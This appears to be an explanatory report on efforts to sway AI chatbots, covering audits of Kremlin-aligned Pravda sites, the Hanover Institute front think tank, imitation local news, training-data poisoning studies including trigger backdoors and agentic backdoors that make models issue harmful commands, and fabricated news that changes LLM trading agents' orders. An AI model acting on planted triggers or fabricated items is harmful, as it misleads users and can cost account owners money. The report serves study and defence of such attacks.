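Two large audits at the end of 2026 seem to contradict each other. The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates news websites for disinformation risk, based its questions on data voids, which are topics with little reliable information online. According to its report, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 percent. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger study they published in the Proceedings of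 the National Academy of Sciences. Their software wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10 percent agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question came from propaganda.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported a claim | Answers that linked to the Pravda network |
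|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories the network had spread | 34%, including repeats with a caveat | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts about the network's claims | 5% | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five general topics about the war | Not measured | Under 1% (two links in all) |
| GDI, October 2026 | Russian claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71%, including claims attributed to Russia | No figure |
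| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and general news about Ukraine | Under 10% | "Sometimes" |

The two most similar studies are those by Alyukov and colleagues and by Greene and Shapiro. Both asked chatbots about Kremlin claims and counted how often the answers agreed with those claims. Both found low rates of agreement, although they tested different models more than a year apart. The later study is far larger and also covers ordinary questions, for which agreement was even lower.

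GDI's 70 percent is the share of answers that repeated a contested claim, whether or not the chatbot presented it as true. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI still counted such answers as repeating the claim. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true 28 percent of the time, and Mistral did so 48 percent of the time. That is about 20 and 34 percent of all their answers about contested claims. These figures are closer to a measure of agreement, and they are still well above Greene and Shapiro's. The most likely reason is that GDI picked only subjects that mainstream media had not covered, where Alyukov and colleagues would also expect chatbots to do worst.

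Asking a chatbot a question only once can also give a misleading result, because its answers can vary. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from saying that there was no evidence to stating that Russia had taken the village.

The share of answers with Pravda links fell from 12 percent in NewsGuard's audit to under 1 percent in the later audit by Maristany de las Casas. AI companies may have blocked the network, or the difference may be due to the second audit's questions, which covered broad subjects such as peace talks and refugees, for which the chatbots had plenty of other sources. Separating the two explanations would require asking the same chatbots the same questions at both dates.

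Two other audits from 2026 cover different sources, so they are not evidence about Pravda. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 chatbot answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation, and found that about one in six supported the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to content from RT and Sputnik, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This may conflict with EU sanctions, but a chatbot that shows a user an RT article on request has not necessarily been misled by it.

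None of the rates in the table measures how answers would change without the Pravda network. The closest test is a small experiment in which GDI asked Claude the same questions with and without a list of 191 blocked sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34). This fits the data-void explanation, since Claude could have found the same claims elsewhere. However, with so few answers, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and GDI chose the list to cover sites that plant hostile narratives in general, not just the Pravda network.

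Blocking sites in search also does not remove what a model learned from them in training. DFRLab has found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of one European model filtered out the network's sites before training, and it cites NewsGuard's one-third figure among the reasons.

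## Fake think tanks and imitation local news sites

Unlike the Pravda sites, which make little effort to look trustworthy, a front publisher presents a sponsor's material as the work of an independent institute or a town newspaper.

Most of the features that make a think tank look real are easy to copy. A front needs a dull, plausible name, a logo, footnotes and tables of contents. Its pages can also include metadata giving a title, date and publisher, which archives often accept without checking. Someone who owns twenty sister sites can use them to supply some of the links that search engines treat as a sign of reputation. A registered address and named staff with a record of earlier work are harder to fake, but a monitor that reads only the page doesn't check for them.

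A respectable name probably influences a language model less than footnotes and figures do, judging by the experiments of Lu and Zhang and of Aggarwal and colleagues.

In *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, Orr Bueno (2026) argues that older front groups tried to persuade people that an independent institution backed a position, whereas the new ones try to get AI systems to treat the institution as real. She adds that such a front doesn't have to publish anything false, so ordinary fact-checking is a poor remedy.

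### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports between August 6 and 14, 2026, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Seventy-three of them appeared on two days. The reports totaled more than 560,000 words and had no named authors. All but one of the headlines opened with a question of the kind people type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?". The Guardian found no staff, no physical address and no sign that the institute exists as a legal entity anywhere.

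Politico reported on the site first, and the AI Incident Database dates the incident to August 14. Responsible Statecraft followed with a longer investigation, *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). According to a disclaimer at the bottom of the site, Piro, a New York production company, distributes the material for the Israeli government's advertising agency.

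Much of the public evidence comes from filings under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who work for a foreign government to disclose it. Piro's filings include an invoice for $900,000 dated April 30 and a later one for $100,000, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. The money came through Havas Media, a European advertising group. Piro also had to file copies of the reports. One of them, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), bears a Justice Department stamp of August 7. The report is dated June 26 and marked as updated on August 6, which is when the institute began publishing, according to The Guardian and Responsible Statecraft. The earlier date may be when somebody did the research, but an archive that used that date would list the report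 as six weeks older than its first known appearance.

After the first press reports, the institute added a page about its funding. There it said that an earlier version had denied any external funding and that this "was true when it was written". That claim is hard to reconcile with the April invoice, unless the earlier version was written more than three months before the first reports appeared.

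On its website, the institute defended the missing names by arguing that findings should be judged by their sources, that the subject attracts harassment, and that the disclosure on every page names the party responsible. But 404 Media found that the articles cite sources without linking to them, which makes it harder for readers to judge the findings that way. According to SecurityLab's *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (2026), the institute also maintains that its sponsor does not choose topics, see drafts or approve conclusions. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the firm's job was to put "accurate, sourced facts into the public record". Israel's foreign ministry has said that the state does not conduct influence operations in the United States.

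### Slanted without being false

Some of the institute's output does look accurate. *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) put 20 questions about the conspiracy theory to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search, and reported that ChatGPT refuted the theory every time, while Reddit's results affirmed it about seven to one. Responsible Statecraft found another report that contradicted the Israeli prime minister by calling foreign funding a weak explanation for antisemitism at universities.

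The slant lies mostly in what the reports emphasise. The Guardian counted 20 reports that responded to accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court had entered a verdict. In 55, the reports cautioned that casualty or aid figures came from "a party to the events", a caveat they applied to both Israeli and Palestinian figures. A 2022 study of antisemitic comments on European media outlets' Facebook pages appeared 454 times across 88 reports, including some on land registration and the death toll in Gaza.

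Each of these statements could be true, so a chatbot that checked them one by one might find nothing to correct and still tell its user that very little about the war can be established. The reports therefore do not fit the definition of information injection very well, since it requires a false claim. Their most misleading feature is the publisher, a government contractor's website that looks like a research institute.

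AI probably wrote most of the text. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 articles through the detection tool GPTZero, which classed 11 as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. 404 Media ran three articles through a different tool, which also classed them as AI-written. Such tools make mistakes, but 354,000 words in two days would be hard to explain without AI.

### Did it work on chatbots?

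Piro's agreement with its client does not state that the work is meant to influence AI systems, as Responsible Statecraft acknowledges. The filings describe informational material to educate the US public. The evidence that the work is also aimed at AI systems is circumstantial but strong. Piro advertises a service called AI Story Optimization, which offers content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". The Guardian also found that the site originally had an llms.txt file, which is used to give AI systems a summary of a website and instructions for reading it. It was the standard file from Res, a company that helps businesses get cited by chatbots, and did not mention Hanover. Res's founder had registered in July as a subcontractor to Piro on the Israeli account, listed as a "digital strategist".

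There is far less evidence of any effect. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT for new research by the Hanover Institute, it linked to four reports but warned of "significant controversy over who funds it and why it exists". The answer was good, but the question was easy because it named the institute, so a search was likely to find the press coverage too. A question about whether there is famine in Gaza doesn't call for a search on who runs Hanover, and a system that condenses pages before reading them may drop a disclosure at the bottom of the page. None of the journalists measured how often chatbots cited the institute in answers to ordinary questions.

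Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute who reported on the site, told The Guardian that Hanover "is and will continue to have success" at influencing chatbots, though so far that is a prediction. He worries more about training data than about search. But the reports went online too late for the July edition of the Common Crawl web archive, and SecurityLab notes that nobody has evidence that any model was trained on them.

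His case is stronger for an older part of the same campaign. Clock Tower X, a firm run by the former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, also works for Israel through Havas. Its contract openly calls for websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Justice Department filings record payments of $15 million to the firm between October 2025 and March 2026. According to Responsible Statecraft, an investigation by the news site Drop Site found that Copilot and Gemini had been trained on the firm's websites. SecurityLab reports that both chatbots, along with Perplexity, cited the sites in tests. A link in an answer is evidence that a chatbot retrieved the page, but not that it was trained on it.

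The disclosure law made the Hanover case unusually easy to document, but the law has gaps. Havas's US subsidiary ended its registration in October 2025, a week after the German branch began paying Clock Tower X directly. Foreign companies that pay contractors directly don't have to file anything, so The Guardian had to piece the campaign together from individual contractors' filings.

### Imitation local news

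Many other sites pose as local newspapers. American journalists call them "pink slime", after a cheap meat filler. CJR's *Hundreds of 'pink slime' local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019) reported that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center had found at least 450 such sites, which mixed automatically written stories with conservative talking points. By August 2020 there were more than 1,200.

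Supporters of the Democrats have also used this method. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described a group of sites in ten states that shared a template and surrounded heavily slanted political news with short items on local sports teams and attractions. Six writers from a progressive news outfit in Washington had contributed to most or all of the sites. CJR's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) describes another site that promoted Democratic candidates, whose operators had sought the exemption from campaign finance rules that news organisations enjoy. The Tow Center's *"Pink Slime" Partisan journalism and the future of local news* reports that both conservative and progressive funders back such sites, but that the great majority belong to Metric Media, a conservative and pro-business network.

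Imitation local news sites also appear outside US politics. *Local News Hijacking* (2025) describes twelve sites run from Romania that posed as Canadian local news and spread false stories about product recalls and driving laws. It also describes 123 sites in 30 countries that a Chinese public relations firm operated for a pro-Beijing campaign.

All these networks began before chatbots with web search were common, so their makers must have been writing for people, or for social media and ordinary search engines. Chatbots can still pick up their pages, as they can with the Pravda network's.

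### Chatbots before the 2026 midterms

In September 2026 two NewsGuard analysts wrote in Politico Magazine that leading chatbots cited partisan sites disguised as local news nearly half the time when asked about midterm candidates and issues that those sites had covered. SEJ's *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) quotes the article. The rate across all questions could be much lower. If the sites had covered one in ten of the subjects that voters ask about, and chatbots cited them on no others, it would be about 5 percent. But a voter who asks about a little-known candidate for the state legislature is asking about a subject that few other sources cover.

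A site's slant suggests which candidates stand to benefit, but it does not prove that those candidates, their party or its donors paid for the site. If the money is American, the operators do not have to file the kind of foreign-agent disclosure that exposed Piro.

The site with the highest citation rates, the Ballot Brief, looks more like a voter guide than a newspaper. One man, whom Werdmuller (2026) describes as right-wing, runs it and builds it with AI. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* quotes the results of Washington Post tests that asked chatbots about the election. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers, and Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established guides from nonprofits, but it often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. A single round of testing can therefore miss a site that is about to become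 a regular source.

### What a citation proves

A citation shows that a chatbot found a page and linked to it, but the page may be entirely accurate. A partisan site can get a polling date right, for example, so the Ballot Brief's citation rates alone don't measure how many of its statements are wrong or slanted.

A link also does not establish that the answer came from the linked page. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC examined 3,000 answers to news questions and found a significant problem in 45 percent, according to the Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*. With errors that common, a chatbot can get a story wrong while linking to a sound article, or get it right while linking to a front. If it would have given the same answer from another source, the front had no effect on the answer. Suppose a chatbot cites a front in 220 of 1,000 answers, and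 180 of those would have been the same without it. The front has then changed 40 answers, or 4 percent, although counting citations would give 22 percent.

The rate at which chatbots cite unreliable sites is easy to overinterpret without knowing how often search engines link to the same sites. In an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, Michigan Public reported. The chatbots also failed less often than the search results, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if the relevant links on the first page offered nothing but false information. The test questions concerned foreign propaganda, so the comparison may not hold for a local election.

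Stronger evidence comes from cases in which AI tools gave false answers. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. This does not show how many voters saw those answers.

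A false chatbot answer misleads people only if they see it and believe it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 9 percent of US adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and another 16 percent said they did so rarely. About half of these users said they at least sometimes came across news they thought was inaccurate. Such doubts may protect them from some planted claims, but probably less from a calm, well-footnoted report with a slant. NewsGuard and the Washington Post counted what chatbots cited, not what voters then thought, so their counts can't show whether the material persuaded anyone. To find out, a researcher would have to give similar voters answers with and without the front's material, then compare their opinions.

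National polls are too crude to substitute for a direct measure of the campaign's effect on opinion. The Guardian cites a Pew survey from April 2026 in which 60 percent of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably, nearly 20 points more than in 2022. An Israeli official complained to the news site Ynet that the government had "paid a lot of money, but the situation only got worse". Cleveland-Stout concludes that the campaign is influencing chatbots without changing the polls. He may be right, but opinion could have fallen further without the campaign, and the April survey came four months before Hanover published its first reports.

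## Planted text in training data

A planted page is much harder to remove from a model trained on it than from a chatbot's search results. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. Each page slightly changes many of these numbers, and its changes are combined with those from every other page, so nobody can later find the page inside the model and delete it.

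Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller set of selected examples to teach the model to answer questions and decline dangerous requests. Someone who can only publish web pages can get text into the pretraining data, but usually not into the post-training data.

### From a web page to a training set

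Much of the text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2007 and offers the archive for free. Common Crawl states that its crawler copies publicly accessible pages without logging in or going behind paywalls. Its October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages. Developers then use software to remove menus, page code, duplicates, and texts that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language. The software also scores the remaining text for quality, but it does not check whether the text is true.

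Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through. They studied reader comments. Of 181,857 archived pages, 3.4 percent had comments. The researchers replaced comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages and ran them through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the remaining filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore:

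0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker would have to plant comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the dataset. The filters removed most pages with comments, planted or genuine (7.2 percent of pages with genuine comments passed), so they offered little protection against planted text in particular. Removing duplicates made no difference, presumably because that step compared whole pages, and two different articles with the same comment aren't duplicates. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, where moderators and spam filters would stop some comments.

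Earlier work concentrated on a few known sources. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods. An attacker could buy expired domains that a dataset still listed and change their content, or edit Wikipedia just before somebody made one of the periodic copies that developers use. Volunteers might undo the edit within minutes, but the copy would preserve it.

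Since then the general web has become a more important target. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, and Graf and colleagues estimate that comments could reach about twice that share of pages. Many reputable news sites refuse to admit AI crawlers, which affects training data too. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites with a file of instructions for crawlers barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites.

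These refusals have changed the mix of state media in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb, a filtered training dataset built from Common Crawl. Among its English pages from state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Most of the last jump came from independent public broadcasters opting out. The classification is debatable, since it counts Voice of America as controlled, but an older version gives a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent. State media of all kinds made up 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, but its share is far larger in some smaller languages, reaching 17.8 percent of all pages in Uyghur.

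### DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl

DFRLab found in its April 2026 audit that Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to copy.

The total is small despite the striking growth. The whole network had published more than 15 million articles by November 2026, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026). Even if all 40,000 English articles were in a single crawl of two billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000. DFRLab is too confident in expecting them to "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, because the effect depends on how much other text the training data contains on the same subjects.

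DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned the Pravda articles. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of the articles. In April 2026 the model was about two generations behind the leading systems. DFRLab chose it because developers rarely release such large models without post-training, which can hide what a model has memorised.

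The researchers therefore tried older propaganda. They gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The model completed a January 2023 RT article almost word for word. The article repeated a Kremlin falsehood about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

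Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger pages, or each article may have appeared too few times for the model to memorise. The test detects only memorised wording, but a model can learn a claim from many differently worded articles without memorising any of them. The RT result is strong evidence that the model trained on the article or a copy of it, but not that a chatbot built on the model would tell users the claim was true.

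Many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content under other names, were archived without their text. The text loads only when a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so these articles were lost before any filtering. Paid press releases on Glassbridge sites did not have this problem. The Llama model reproduced one almost verbatim, in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War.

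There is stronger evidence that state media can change a model's answers through training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in an open training dataset, or 1.64 percent, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then gave an older open model, Llama 2 13B, additional training on such material. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. The state produced these articles for human readers, so this was not planted content. Because the extra training came at the end, each document probably had more influence than it would have had among billions of others in pretraining.

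### What 250 documents can do

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that 250 planted documents were enough to compromise language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained the models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Each planted document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents.

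Text length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the planted share was:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

Previous studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as their smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents was enough to compromise both. They found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

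These results do not show that 250 articles can change what a model says about a war. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so the model was not trained on any clean documents that paired it with a different response. A model trained on 250 articles claiming a city has fallen may also be trained on thousands reporting that it has not. People who ask about the city also won't type a trigger phrase, so the model would have to repeat the false claim in response to ordinary questions. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow range of behaviours and that more complex ones might need more documents. They also did not test whether the gibberish response would persist after post-training.

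In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 documents for each false claim, 160 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. The documents described a world in which the claim was true, with supporting details and consequences. Afterward, the model's answers usually supported plausible falsehoods, such as a made-up explanation of how Roman concrete repairs itself, even after counterarguments from another model. Claims that contradicted basic science held up much less well. A false report of a recent battle is closer to the plausible kind, because little that a model has already learned would contradict it. Fewer than 40,000 documents may be enough, since Waight and colleagues changed a model's political tone with 6,400.

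In *Layer of Truth* (2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka varied the amount of competing true text. They continued training existing models on true and false statements about the same 52 subjects. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9 percent of cases. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the statements were false, and to over 55 percent when at least 90 percent were. All the runs were the same length, so a higher share of false statements also meant more of them, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. Still, the results suggest that accurate coverage gives considerable protection. A data void lacks that protection, so 250 articles about an obscure village might have much more effect than 250 about Kyiv.

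### Whether later training removes a claim

Post-training can weaken planted opinions. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. This text made up one in every 1,000 training tokens. After pretraining, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a model without the planted text. Clean post-training cut this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Their smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, whereas the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

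Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with size. They used the same rate of planted documents, which looked ordinary and stated that a particular cue called for a particular harmful command. They then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer as agents. With a natural-looking cue, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 percent for the smallest. An artificial cue worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts even in the largest model.

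One likely reason for the difference is that clean post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions about companies but rarely includes the planted cue, so it doesn't weaken the rule. A false claim about a war might fade only if post-training covers similar questions. Both teams used models far smaller than today's leading systems, which may not follow either trend.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether further training could repair models that had learned the wrong capitals for a set of countries. After training on text that left out those countries, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals restored correct direct answers, and the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4 percent of comparisons.

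But the correction did not always fix decisions that depended on those answers. In a guessing game, a fixed program used a model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. With the corrected models, it picked the right city 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing at random. Models that had never learned the false capitals but received the same corrective training reached 88.4 percent. The 10.8 percent result came from models whose earlier training had replaced the true statements with false ones. When the two had appeared side by side, as they would for most subjects on the web, the corrected models still reached 82.7 percent.

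Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons, and had charged 24 over fires they believed were deliberately lit. After this training, 15 of 36 answers about the fires mentioned arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a developer who searched the answers for that number would have missed the other eight.

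### Is full retraining the only cure?

DFRLab says that once harmful content is part of a model, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a finished model to undo the influence of particular training texts. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term, and cites tests in which these methods often failed to remove behaviour planted through several kinds of poisoning.

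*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a better result, recovering about 85 percent of the original behaviour in models that summarise text. In that experiment, the defenders had access to the specialised dataset used for additional training, and planted examples made up 10 percent of it. Finding 250 planted pages among billions would be much harder.

Unlearning methods quickly become less effective when a developer has identified less than 80 percent of the harmful data, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026). Retraining has a similar weakness. If an attacker gets 1,000 planted pages into a training set and the developer finds 700, a model retrained without those 700 would still learn from the other 300, which is more than Souly and colleagues needed to implant their gibberish response.

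DFRLab is too pessimistic about a single known falsehood, because training on the correct facts can fix a model's direct answer without retraining it from scratch. But none of these studies found a cheap method that reliably removes everything a model has learned from planted text, and full retraining removes the influence only of pages that somebody has found. When developers train new models, as they regularly do, they can leave out known propaganda sites, as the developers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network. This doesn't fix older open models that people have already downloaded and still use.

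## Fabricated news and trading agents

A false news item can change a trading agent's next order, whereas text planted in training data may take months to reach a product. The effect is easy to measure because the agent decides to buy, sell or hold a certain number of shares.

Simple trading agents make a single call to a language model, which turns prices, account details and news into an order. In larger agents, several models act as analysts and summarise the news and prices for another model, which makes the trades.

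Retail brokers began connecting such agents to customers' accounts in 2026. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed Robinhood, which counted more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September. That figure does not show how many of the agents read news, how much money they control or how often a customer approves their trades. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about AI trading, some about herding.

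### What counts as a successful attack

In an October 2026 study, Wang and Saxena collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and ExxonMobil, from a small agent they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agent follows price trends and holds at most one position at a time. They recorded its decision on ordinary news, then added one planted item and ran it again, ten times in the main test.

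The attack success rate is the share of these later runs in which the action or the number of shares differs from the original decision. Suppose the agent originally decided to hold a stock. If it sells in six of ten runs with a planted news item, buys in one and holds in three, the attack success rate is 70 percent.

The purchase counts even if the planted item was bad news. Wang and Saxena count any changed decision because it can be worth money to somebody, such as a trader who has bet on a fall. A measure this broad could also pick up random variation, so they ran the agent 150 times without planted text, and no decision changed. In a separate test with 22 kinds of false event, 474 of the 543 changed decisions (87 percent) went in the direction the item suggested. In another 60 of the changed decisions, bad news led the agent to drop a planned purchase. The measure therefore mostly captures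 real influence, but it does not show whether the agent's owner lost money.

| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| A fake table of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion credited to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has shifted | 50.7% |
| All five kinds of false information | 61.7% |
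| Planted instructions | 13.8% |

The distinction between the last two rows is not entirely clear. A quarter of the planted instructions were meant to make the agent misuse tools it did not have, and excluding them raises the rate for instructions to 16.2 percent. The one-sided selections also included a direction to decide on that evidence alone, so they are partly instructions. Neither problem undermines the main result, because false reports of events contain no instructions and had the highest rate.

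Two of the 25 false items changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. One reported that a chief executive had been arrested, and the other that a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue. Wang and Saxena count each stock as one independent case because repeated runs on the same stock resemble each other. With only 15 cases, the results are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent of stocks.

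### Credibility cues, positions and crowded feeds

Surface signs of credibility sometimes mattered more than the claim. When Wang and Saxena removed either the mention of a source or the signs of urgency from the report of the arrest, its success rate fell from 100 percent to zero, even though the claim was unchanged. Calling a report unconfirmed reduced success by 60 to 80 percent. Genuine breaking news also cites sources and conveys urgency, so an agent trained to ignore these cues would also miss real events.

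The fall to zero is weak evidence about trading agents in general because it comes from one claim about one stock, with five runs for each wording. Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent gives weight to attribution that a forecaster ignores, but Lu and Zhang's forecasting test changed the publisher's label and kept the wording of the report the same.

The attacks' success rate varied more between stocks than between kinds of falsehood, ranging from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon. Much of this variation seems to come from what the agent already planned to do, which was to hold ten of the stocks and buy the other five. Fake indicator tables changed 91 percent of the decisions to hold but only 12 percent of the decisions to buy. These tables suggested that the price would rise, so an agent that was already buying had little reason to change its order. False reports of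 events, by contrast, changed every decision to buy and 69 percent of the decisions to hold.

In another test, the agent already owned the stock and was going to sell its shares even without the planted news. None of the planted items changed its decision, but bad news could only have given it another reason to sell, so the result does not show that the agent resisted it. Counting changed decisions can also miss the effect of bad news on agents that own no shares. A false report of good earnings changed 71 percent of these agents' decisions and one of bad earnings only 22 percent, probably because an agent with no shares often does nothing in response to bad news.

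Wang and Saxena surrounded one false item with 12, 60, 120 or 240 other headlines for each of three stocks, and the agent's decision still changed in all 60 runs. However, they drew the extra headlines from a pool of only twelve, all about the wider economy. None contradicted the false item or concerned the same company. The test shows that adding irrelevant news does not stop a specific claim from changing the decision, but it does not show how the agent would react to a denial.

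The agent's decisions depended on which company a report was about. When a report named a company other than the one the agent was trading, the decision changed only 7 percent of the time. Most of these changes involved related companies, such as Nvidia and other technology firms.

### GPT-5 and other models

More capable models were not reliably safer. Wang and Saxena tested five of the strongest items on five stocks, three times each. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 65 percent of cases, the larger GPT-4o in 44 percent, and the reasoning model GPT-5 in 45 percent.

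False reports of events changed 93 percent of GPT-4o's decisions and 43 percent of GPT-5's. The fake indicator table, which conflicted with the real indicators the models were given, changed none of GPT-4o's decisions but 60 percent of GPT-5's. The report of an arrest changed none of GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks in which it had no position, but it changed between 33 and 100 percent of its decisions on the three it had already bet would rise.

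GPT-5's overall figure is less certain than GPT-4o-mini's. Wang and Saxena could not reduce the randomness in GPT-5's answers, so they used its most common decision in three ordinary runs as the baseline. Some of the 45 percent may therefore be normal variation.

Most of the figures so far come from runs in which the planted item appeared at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. No real attacker would add such a label. Wang and Saxena therefore also placed false items at the top of the news as ordinary headlines, and tested four inexpensive or mid-priced models on three stocks:

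| Model | Labelled item at the end | Unlabelled item at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test that used only labelled items. Wang and Saxena changed the label and the position together, so their test cannot separate the two effects. They also picked the 12 items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, and a random selection would probably have produced lower rates.

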